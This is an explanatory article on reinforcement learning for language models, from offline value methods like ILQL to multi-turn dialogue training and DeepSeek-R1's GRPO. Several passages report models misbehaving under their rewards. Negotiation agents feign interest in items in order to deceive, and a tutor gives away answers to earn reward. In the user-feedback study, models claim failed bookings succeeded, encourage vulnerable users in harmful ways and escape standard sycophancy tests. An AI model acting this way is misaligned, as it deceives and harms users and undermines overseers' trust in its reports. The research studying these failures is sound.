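In Wordle, a player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word, and colours show after each attempt which letters are right. Players had posted these colours on Twitter without the words they guessed. Snell and colleagues filled in words that fitted the colours in about 215,000 games and gave the model −1 for each wrong guess. ILQL scored −2.13, compared with −2.23 for single-step RL, −2.38 for filtered fine-tuning and −2.61 for plain fine-tuning. A strategy that always chose the most informative word scored −1.75.

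The researchers also built a set of games with the same trap as the film example. In 9% of the games, a strong player played well throughout. In 45.5%, another player copied the strong player's first two guesses and then repeated them until the game was lost. A mediocre player played the remaining 45.5%. Most games with the strong opening were therefore lost. Single-step RL preferred the mediocre player's moves, while ILQL more often gave higher values to the strong opening.

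In the ordinary Wordle games, ILQL scored −6.00 when it chose the token with the highest Q-value and ignored πβ, which means that every guess in every game was wrong. In the picture game with the yes/no penalty, however, ignoring πβ gave the best score. A likely reason is that the weight on the pessimism term was 1 in the picture game but only 0.0001 in Wordle, so in Wordle only πβ kept the model from choosing strings of letters that nobody had tried.

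### Reddit comments with perfect scores

Snell and colleagues also trained models to reply to Reddit comments, using four million recorded comments. One reward came from OpenAI's toxicity filter, which gave 0, −5 or −10 as toxicity increased. Another gave +10 for comments with a positive number of upvotes and 0 for the rest. A third used a separate network's prediction of those upvotes. The same network scored all the models trained on upvotes, because the researchers could not post the models' comments and count real votes.

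| Method | Toxicity reward | Real upvotes | Predicted upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | 0.0 | 9.83 | 10.0 |
| Single-step RL | 0.0 | 6.23 | 10.0 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −0.74 | 7.06 | 7.86 |
| Plain fine-tuning | −3.51 | 4.87 | 4.87 |

ILQL and single-step RL tie on two of the three rewards, so those two did not require repeated improvement. Both methods do better than filtered fine-tuning, which learns only from good examples and so gets no information about what to avoid. The researchers tested this explanation by randomly relabelling the moderately toxic comments as either harmless or highly toxic. The score for filtered fine-tuning fell to −1.61, while the best settings of both RL methods still scored 0. A value estimate averages over this noise, whereas filtering keeps every bad comment that happened to get a good label.

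In a small study with 41 people, raters judged none of 164 comments from the strongest setting of ILQL to be toxic, compared with 43 of 159 from plain fine-tuning. But ILQL's comments varied very little when it scored highest. Entropy, the measure of variety, was about 138 for comments from the plain fine-tuned model. It was 2 when ILQL had a perfect toxicity score, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely comments. It was 0.18 when ILQL scored 9.83 on upvotes, so the model must nearly always have written the same reply to a given comment.

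Lowering β restored the variety. At β = 4, ILQL scored −0.47 on toxicity with an entropy of 151, better than filtered fine-tuning on both measures.

Both upvote models scored −5.00 on the toxicity filter with no variation, which means the filter rated essentially every comment moderately toxic. The upvote reward did not include politeness. It is also unclear whether readers would have upvoted the comments, because one of the models had trained on predictions from the same network that later scored it, and human raters could not judge upvotes reliably.

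### Why value learning is hard to scale

All of these experiments used GPT-2 small, a modest model even in 2022. Both dialogue partners and most of the judges were programs. Training ILQL took about twice as long as fine-tuning. It uses three networks during training: πβ, the network that estimates values, and a slowly updated copy that provides more stable targets for V. Writing replies after training still requires two of them.

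A larger budget would not necessarily solve the underlying difficulty, which is that the targets in value learning depend on the network's own estimates and so change as it learns. In next-token training, the correct answer for each position stays fixed. Levine told Imbue that value learning is fixed-point iteration disguised as gradient descent. Fixed-point iteration repeatedly recalculates the estimates from each other until they stop changing, rather than steadily reducing a fixed loss.

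Levine suspected that this also turns a helpful feature of deep learning into a harmful one. Large networks trained on fixed answers tend to find simple solutions that work on new examples, even though they have enough parameters to memorize the data. In value learning, they sometimes fit the errors in their early targets, and sometimes settle on solutions that are too simple and lose important detail. Levine admitted that researchers only partly understood this. In experiments on Atari games, his students and colleagues at Google found that it helped to use networks perhaps twice the size needed for supervised learning, though he doubted that size fully solved the problem.

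Long conversations are harder for methods that work token by token. With ILQL's discount of 0.99, a reward 100 tokens later counts for 37% of its value, and a reward 500 tokens later for less than 1%. A discount closer to 1 would preserve more of the reward, but training would still have to pass it back through the value estimates for every token in between.

### From tokens to whole replies

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *ArCHer*, where ILQL took more than ten days to train on one task and filtered fine-tuning took less than one day. They therefore estimated values for whole replies, which leaves far fewer steps between a choice and its result. A policy gradient then trains the model token by token, using the estimated advantage of the complete reply as the reward. By their analysis, estimating values for each token instead can make the worst-case error about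 7.6 times as large for replies of 64 tokens.

Snell and colleagues had found the opposite in the picture game, where a version of ILQL that estimated the value of whole questions scored slightly worse and took four times as long to produce a dialogue. But the questions in that game were only a few words long. Their version also had to write several candidate questions and choose one, whereas ArCHer trains the model to write better replies.

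ArCHer's main results come from training with live interaction, which is easier because the interaction can reveal wrong estimates. Its offline results illustrate distributional shift. In Twenty Questions, where the model tries to identify a hidden word, a version that stayed close to the recorded questions scored −14.1, compared with −15.4 for filtered fine-tuning and −16.8 for plain fine-tuning. A version trained to maximize estimated values without that constraint scored −20, the worst possible score.

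ILQL adds new output layers for Q and V with random starting weights, so the values make no direct use of the token probabilities the model learned from text. *Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) stores the values in those probabilities instead. It trains on the recorded tokens with the next-token loss, but weights each token by its estimated value and spreads the remaining weight over all the other tokens.

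Q-SFT's cautious estimates undervalue good actions that are rare in the data. The support firm from the discussion of Levine's essay is an example, if each message counts as one action in a large vocabulary. The learned probability of a message is roughly how often technicians sent it multiplied by how often it worked, which is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for reinstalling the driver and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for asking about the operating system. When Q-SFT passes values back to earlier steps, it divides each number by how often technicians sent the message, which recovers the success rates. But its final rule for choosing tokens uses the learned probabilities without dividing, so it would still favour reinstalling the driver.

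Q-SFT nevertheless did well in tests on small models. The last row of this table is the average success rate over six kinds of household task in a simulated home:

| Task | Plain fine-tuning | ILQL | Q-SFT | Larger model with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Wordle | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 | −4.96 |
| Twenty Questions | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 | −13.2 |
| Household tasks | 14% | 10% | 22% | 21% |

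ILQL did worse than plain fine-tuning in chess and on the household tasks. Hong and colleagues cite two earlier evaluations in which Q-learning methods often did worse than supervised ones on language tasks. When they used larger versions of GPT-2 and only a tenth of the Twenty Questions data, Q-SFT did significantly better than ILQL, as they would expect if Q-SFT preserved more of what the model had learned from text. The largest of these models was only about five times as large as the one used for the table.

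Researchers still use ILQL and its relatives. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats ILQL as one of two popular methods for learning from recorded interactions. The other method trains Q directly on the rewards that came later in the records, so its targets don't depend on Q's own estimates. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) keeps ILQL's paired estimates but applies them to whole utterances.

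*DiPS* (2026) uses implicit Q-learning, the method that ILQL adapted, for conversations that try to persuade people to evacuate in an emergency. At each turn, it chooses a dialogue policy, which then writes the reply. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) replaces the single value with predictions of several observable user behaviours, which makes the estimates easier to interpret. Apart from the work on synthetic trajectories, these later methods mostly make decisions less often than once per token.

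### Why large laboratories mostly chose policy gradients

The evidence on this question is indirect and comes largely from researchers who develop value-based methods. Hong and colleagues point to the difference in tasks. Policy gradients work well for answering a question, which takes one reply. A value function helps mainly over several turns, and until recently most commercial training rewarded single replies.

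Policy gradients were also more reliable. Their update is nearly the same as next-token training, so they can start directly from a pretrained model's probabilities. PPO trains a value function, but uses it to assign credit to text the model has already written. ILQL uses its value estimates to choose the text, so an overrated token can appear in the reply immediately. Zhou and colleagues tried standard Q-learning on individual tokens and could not get it to solve any part of their tasks.

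The main argument for offline RL was that online RL needs too much live interaction. In Twenty Questions, Zhou and colleagues found that PPO needed more than 100,000 games to reach a score that ArCHer reached with fewer than 1,000. That difference is decisive for a small firm training on live conversations with customers, but it matters much less when a program can judge each attempt, because a laboratory can then generate as many attempts as its computers allow.

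Levine had acknowledged an exception of this kind in his 2022 essay. He thought it would be reasonable to use large amounts of interaction to train one very general model once, at great expense, but not to do so for every separate application. The large laboratories were training general models in this way. He also told Imbue that human feedback was a pragmatic choice for a company that needed results immediately, because the company could hire many people to correct the model.

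Training a model with rewards for whole conversations doesn't require ILQL's approach either. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) notes that older multi-turn algorithms are hard to transfer to language models because the number of possible texts is enormous. It instead adapts a method based on GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. The model produces several complete conversations and receives one reward at the end of each.

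## Conversations rewarded for an outcome several turns later

Negotiation suits RL on whole conversations because the final deal gives each side a score. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided a small set of books, hats and balls. The whole set was worth 10 points to each person, but they valued individual items differently and couldn't see each other's values. Both scored zero if they didn't agree.

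The researchers first trained a small recurrent network to imitate these dialogues. It wrote fluent messages but compromised too readily. They then had a copy of this network negotiate with the original and trained the copy with a policy gradient, using the points it won as the reward. They also tried rollouts, in which the model drafts ten possible messages, simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sends the message with the best average score. Rollouts are planning in Levine's sense but involve no further training.

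| Method | Points against the imitating model | Points against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| RL | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| RL and rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Lewis and colleagues' claim that their RL models outperformed the imitating model in negotiations with people holds only for negotiations that ended in a deal, where RL alone averaged 6.4 points and imitation 6.2. When negotiations without a deal count as zero, RL alone does worse than imitation. The model with both RL and rollouts outscored its human partners, but many of them refused to make a deal with it. It tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the simulated partner than on people, who often preferred zero points to giving in.

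The models also learned to write "I agree" and then make a counter-offer, which annoyed people. In the human dialogues, messages that began with "I agree" usually came at the end, so the simulated partner seldom kept bargaining after one.

When the researchers let both models learn, their language drifted away from human English. The reward depended only on points, so the models lost none by writing strangely as long as they understood each other. Lewis and colleagues therefore kept the partner model fixed and added one round of imitation after every four RL updates, which served a similar purpose to the KL penalty.

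They also found many cases of a model showing interest in items that were worthless to it and later conceding them as a "compromise". In one, only the two hats had any value to the model. It first asked for everything except the ball, then gave up the books and took the hats, for a perfect score of 10. Lewis and colleagues call this learning to deceive. The reward did favour such messages, but a high score can't show whether the model represented its partner's beliefs or had only learned that large opening demands lead to better deals.

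### Practice conversations written by a language model

Most tasks have no archive of several thousand scored conversations. For *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) had GPT-3.5 write the conversations instead. The model first invented a range of people for each task, such as travellers with different budgets and tastes. It then wrote dialogues between these people and an agent, following instructions on whether the agent should succeed or fail. The invented people tended to reveal their preferences before the agent asked, which would have made questions pointless, so GPT-3.5 also revised the dialogues to bring the preferences out gradually.

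The researchers then used ILQL, the offline method described earlier, to train the much smaller GPT-2 on these dialogues. The reward was 1 for a successful conversation and 0 for a failure. No real customers were involved, so GPT-2 learned which questions lead to success with people as simulated by GPT-3.5. This approach is close to how Levine had proposed combining language models with RL.

In one task, the agent explained a concept from RL to a person whose background it had to find out. In the other, it acted as a travel agent and recommended one of 18 activities. Twelve people talked to the trained model and to GPT-3.5, which was prompted to gather information. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated their satisfaction with the trained model at 4.2 for teaching and 4.1 for travel, compared with 2.4 and 3.5 for GPT-3.5, which asked its questions in long questionnaires. With 50 simulated travellers,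 the trained model's first recommendation was right 44% of the time and GPT-3.5's 18%, although both eventually recommended the right activity in most cases (86% and 82%).

These comparisons don't separate the effect of RL from that of the practice data, since a model that only imitated the revised dialogues might also ask short questions. Hong and colleagues compared RL with imitation only on difficult situations they had chosen, such as a pupil who overestimates what they know. Participants read and rated the resulting dialogues. When the pupil didn't understand an explanation, a model that imitated successful dialogues paraphrased it, while the RL model asked more about the pupil's background. In the teaching task, the RL model scored 4.0 for the quality of its questions, and the imitating models scored 1.9 and 2.2. In the travel task, these scores were nearly equal, at 2.6 for the RL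 model and 2.5 and 2.2 for the imitating models, though people were much more satisfied with the RL model overall.

### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a more general assistant to look ahead. To score a reply m, they add it to the conversation so far and let a simulated user and the assistant continue for a few turns. The reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

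reward(m) = E[R(conversation so far + m + continuation)]

R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's rating

The task score compares the final result with a known target. The middle term penalizes conversations that take long to read and write, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. The last term is another language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

In one example, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote one immediately, and without being asked, made it put everything in lower case and remove common words. CollabLLM first asked which options the user wanted. A judge that rated the two replies without considering later turns preferred the immediate answer. Both replies scored zero for working code, because the first was wrong and the second contained no code. After two or three simulated turns, the question scored far higher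 because it had led to a correct program. Levine thought single-step RL could not give a clarifying question this kind of credit.

Wu and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B and used GPT-4o-mini to simulate the user. PPO is the most conventional RL method they tried. They also count direct preference optimization (DPO) as RL. Its online version generates new pairs of replies during training and ranks them by reward.

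| Method | Document editing, BLEU | Code passing its tests | Mathematics, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Original model, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuning on high-reward replies | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The paper's headline 18.5% improvement in task performance is the average relative gain of online DPO over the model with the prompt. The absolute gains are 1.8, 2 and 4 points. The judge's rating of engagement rose much more (from 62 to 92 in document editing), but the reward also included a rating of this kind.

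The researchers then asked 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a document with one of three assistants. They report that CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and that people took 10.4% less time than with the original model and 15.6% less than with the prompted one. One person complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Participants also rated their own documents higher with CollabLLM, but nobody else judged them.

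Training CollabLLM to look ahead also made it ask for clarification more often when the request was already clear. On a separate set of questions about short passages, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the unambiguous ones, up from 10%.

### A tutor rewarded for a later test

Levine had imagined a tutor whose reward is a student's score on a later exam. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, built a version of it with a simulated student. The student is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with fixed weights. It attempts a mathematics problem 16 times, which gives its initial success rate p₀. It then works through a similar problem with the tutor and attempts the first problem another 16 times, with success rate p₁. If the student has improved, the tutor's reward is based on

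gain = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

A student that goes from 4 right answers to 10 has made half of the possible improvement, so the gain is 0.5. (The reward also shrinks if the tutor writes too much.)

An earlier system retested the student on the tutored problem with the tutor's messages still visible, so the tutor could earn reward most easily by giving away the answer. Macina and colleagues therefore test the student on a different problem and show it only its own messages from the tutoring conversation.

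They found that even this doesn't stop the tutor from giving away answers. A tutor trained on the learning reward alone did so in 61% of dialogues, and its students learned just as much as those of a tutor that held back. The habit survived because the policy gradient gives the same weight to two ways of tutoring that earn the same reward, so training doesn't shift the model from one to the other. Macina and colleagues had to add a fixed penalty for any dialogue in which a separate language model found that the tutor had made a factual error or given away the solution.

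With these rules, the replies of a 9-billion-parameter tutor beat those of human teachers in 82% of comparisons, up from 38% before training. For a 27-billion-parameter tutor, the figure rose only from 82% to 89%. A model trained to recognize good teaching made these judgments, and no human pupils took part.

The training also changed how the model taught, without any instruction to change. The model pushed students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often as before, and it largely stopped withdrawing its help. Human teachers withdraw help, for example by setting independent work, so that pupils learn to manage alone. The benefits appear over many lessons, but the reward covered only one problem.

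### Dividing the credit among replies

When the reward comes at the end of a conversation, the simplest method gives every reply in it the same weight. In the earlier support firm example, 32% of all conversations succeed, but 80% of those that open with a question about the operating system do. With the average as a baseline, the question gets a weight of +0.68 when the conversation succeeds and −0.32 when it fails, or +0.48 on average. A remark such as "thanks for waiting" in the same conversation gets the same weights, even though it fixed nothing. If the remark appears equally often in all conversations, its weights average out to zero, but long conversations contain many such remarks, and it takes many samples for all their weights to cancel out.

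*MICA* (2026) trains models for emotional support by combining an immediate score for each reply with the rewards that come later. The paper explains that generating several replies at every turn and comparing what follows from each is difficult because the number of conversations grows exponentially. Eight replies at each of ten turns make more than a billion conversations. Training a value function instead is also difficult, because its errors can build up over a long conversation. CollabLLM limits the computation by following each reply for only a few turns.

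Other work adds information about individual replies. *VETTA* (2026) estimates one set of values for whole replies and another for the tokens within them, then combines the two in a PPO update. *MIMESIS* (2026) turns the simulated user's private thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on each reply. The assistant learns from these notes during training but doesn't receive them in use.

### Simulated users and real ones

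Nearly all of this training relies on simulated people, who are easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that customer service agents succeeded with 63.6% of real people and up to 77.8% of simulated ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of real customers' messages. Simulated customers also volunteered the information an agent needed, so training with them would do little to teach an assistant to ask for it. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks.

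Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much this matters. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same RL algorithm and judges, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to play a user, which is the usual choice. Another was the same language model fine-tuned on messages real users had typed to chatbots.

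In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-player won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance, although its reward had risen during training. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%. In automatic tests, using a larger model made the fine-tuned simulator more useful but did not improve the role-player. The choice of simulator mattered most in creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics and coding, where a right answer depends less on how the user behaves.

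CollabLLM's simulated user was also role-playing, yet people preferred the trained assistant. CollabLLM used a larger model and narrower tasks than Suh and colleagues did, and its reward was partly based on known targets. Any of these differences could explain why only CollabLLM's gains carried over to people.

### Training on users' approval

Levine had warned that RL could make bots much better at influencing people for someone else's benefit. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested a case with no malicious developer, five months before OpenAI gave GPT-4o a reward based on users' thumbs-up. In each round, a small Llama model talked to simulated users, who approved or disapproved of its replies. An algorithm called KTO then made approved replies more probable and disapproved ones less so. Williams and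 colleagues describe this as RL. It shares RL's essential loop, in which the model generates new conversations each round and learns from the feedback on them, though it isn't a policy-gradient method like PPO.

In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without their knowing. Users tended to disapprove when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. Levine had described this outcome in his aside about a customer who merely believes the issue is resolved. In other settings, the model learned to agree with extreme political views and to encourage harmful habits.

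In simulated therapy conversations, the researchers then made only 2% of users prone to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Making vulnerable users rare does little to prevent this, because the formula for π* applies to each prompt separately. The best-scoring reply to a vulnerable user is therefore the same whether such users make up 2% of the population or all of it. Their rarity does leave fewer examples to train on, but 2% was enough for the model to learn the behavior.

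The safeguards only partly worked. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful stopped the false claims about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. Common tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change, and they showed no difference for the model that targeted 2% of users.

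All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows what a model can learn from such feedback, but not how many real people would give it. It is also weak evidence about long-range manipulation, since the conversations had only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly.

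### Political persuasion and accuracy

The outcome a company cares about can also differ from the quality of the replies. When its developers used *TRACER* (2026), a simulator trained on real customer-service conversations, to compare marketing bots, better replies did not necessarily bring more sales.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on persuasion. In it, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved compared with a control group. The researchers used two methods to make models more persuasive, neither of which was RL. In one, they fine-tuned open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. In the other, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply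 would change the person's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged.

On the open models, imitating persuasive conversations added a statistically insignificant 0.26 percentage points of opinion change, while choosing replies by their predicted effect added 2.32 points. This supports Levine's expectation that optimizing for people's responses persuades better than copying what people write, though the optimization happened while the model was in use. Choosing replies this way made an 8-billion-parameter model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points on commercial models that were already extensively trained.

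The same selection lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points, while imitation raised it by 4.89. The trade-off was larger between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what changed in training between them, so it's unclear whether RL was responsible.

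The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and those that made the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. A reward for changing minds could therefore make a model less truthful even if lying doesn't make it more persuasive, because the reward doesn't penalize errors.

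## DeepSeek-R1 and rewards for correct answers

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a short program can compute the reward without a rater or simulated user. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied mostly on such rewards to train the two models described in *DeepSeek-R1*, which came out as a preprint in January 2025 and in *Nature* that September. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a researcher calls the work "quite influential" in the field.

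The first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried. The prompt specified only that the reasoning go between one pair of tags and the answer between another.

The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and to correct use of the tags. A program checked accuracy by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the model's code on test cases. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided reward models here because it had seen language models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

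At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek estimates that the computing time cost $202,000, not counting the training of the base model.

### Learning from a group of answers

DeepSeek trained the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO, the older algorithm, needs a value function, and DeepSeek saw two problems with that. The network that computes it is usually about as large as the language model. It would also have to predict from half a chain of reasoning whether the final answer will be right, although the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO instead compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. If the G answers have rewards r₁, …, r_G, the advantage of answer i is

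Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so a mistaken step in a right answer also becomes more probable. A right answer gets a larger advantage when right answers are rarer, and it would have been +2.65 if only one of the eight had been right.

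If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Even with 16 answers, a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will get them all wrong 85% of the time.

The training objective is the average over the answers of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ) − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Here ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. As in PPO, the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. The last term is a weak KL penalty, with β = 0.001. DeepSeek replaced the reference model π_ref with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty measured R1-Zero's distance from the original base model only during the first 400 steps.

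In DeepSeek's comparison on a set of mathematics problems, PPO did much worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage was therefore that it required less computation. Some later projects dropped the KL penalty, but *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the work, lists two that kept it and still improved their models.

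### What R1-Zero learned

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for high school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the model answered each problem several times and only its most common answer counted. Both 77.9% and 86.7% are well above the average human competitor's score.

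Some of these problems may have been in the base model's training text. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions word for word, but concedes that this misses paraphrases. China's 2024 national mathematics olympiad is a better test, because it took place after the base model's training data ended. R1-Zero solved 88.1% of those problems. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model made from the same base model by more conventional training, solved 43.2%.

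R1-Zero's reasoning also grew much longer, to thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. Suppose a model's first attempt is right half the time, and checking would fix two out of five mistakes. Answers that include a check are then right 70% of the time. If half the answers in a group include a check, those answers get an average advantage of about +0.2 and the others about −0.2, so checking becomes more common and answers get longer.

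DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in the model's reasoning, and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. Longer answers contain more words of every kind, which may account for part of the increase. "Wait" was almost absent early on and surged after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as a sign that the model learned different kinds of reflection at different stages. However, DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length at about step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

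It is also unclear how much of this behaviour was new. DeepSeek notes that the base model's training text contained a lot of written-out reasoning, including many answers by OpenAI's models that people had posted on the web. DeepSeek had not added these on purpose. RL may have made the model use a way of writing it had already learned from text.

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single answer. The base model had learned from text in both languages, and the reward did not favor keeping to one, although readers would have preferred that.

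### Why the released model had other rewards

DeepSeek wanted R1, the model it released to the public, to be readable and useful for more than problems with known answers. It trained R1 in four stages:

- fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning
- RL for correct answers, with an added reward for the share of words in the right language
- fine-tuning the base model afresh on about 800,000 examples, some 600,000 of them reasoning that the previous stage's model had produced and that reached the right answer
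- RL with a mixture of rewards for correctness, language, helpfulness and safety

R1's first training examples came from R1-Zero. People and another language model rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural style, usually replacing "we" with "I". DeepSeek warns that it largely designed this vivid style itself, and that the style does not indicate human-like intelligence.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports scores after each stage. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard are tests in which GPT-4 judges replies to general requests:

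| Model | AIME 2024 | Following format instructions | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% | 53.6% |
| After readable examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% | 77.0% |
| After RL for correct answers | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% | 73.2% |
| After 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% | 75.6% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% | 92.3% |

RL for correct answers raised the AIME score by 15 points and changed the general scores little. The final stage raised the general scores but changed the AIME score little. Part of its gain on ArenaHard was to be expected, because DeepSeek had trained the helpfulness reward model on preferences obtained from DeepSeek-V3 with ArenaHard's judging instructions. But people liked R1 too, and a week after its release it shared first place on Chatbot Arena when the ranking corrected for the style of replies.

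In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the language reward kept the reasoning in one language and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered programming scores.

### Many attempts at the same problem

R1-Zero's improvement on AIME could mean that RL taught it to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems the base model solved only occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%.

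RL can make a model more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, and RL raises one chance to 60% and lowers the other to zero. Average accuracy rises from 5% to 30%, while pass@64, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts, falls from 96% to 50%.

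Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that involve pictures. They compared RL models with the models they had started from, usually versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Other groups had trained the RL models for mathematics and programming, and Yue and colleagues trained the one for pictures themselves. The RL models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference.

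They also listed which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the RL model solved 20 and its starting model solved 23. The starting model solved all but one of the RL model's 20.

In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it at intervals. The table gives its scores on similar problems it hadn't trained on, and on MATH500, an easier set:

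| Training steps | Similar problems, 1 attempt | Similar problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the model had made most of its gain on single attempts and had lost almost nothing over 256. Of six models trained for a comparable time with different RL algorithms, three matched or slightly beat the base model over 256 attempts on the similar problems, and all six did on MATH500. The claim that base models consistently do better is therefore too strong for this experiment, although a clearer decline came with further training.

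Repetition may explain some of that decline. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps cover the 2,000 training problems about 29 times, whereas R1-Zero went through its problems 1.6 times. By the end, the model solved 42.5% of the training problems in one attempt but only 28.3% of the others.

Loss of variety also explains part of why the RL model does worse than the base model over many attempts. When the researchers raised the RL model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, it did slightly better over many attempts but still fell short. Adding a small KL penalty greatly lowered accuracy over 128 attempts and didn't improve it on a single attempt. In theory the penalty should preserve the base model's mix of right answers, so this result supports Dymetman's doubt that real training reaches the theoretical optimum.

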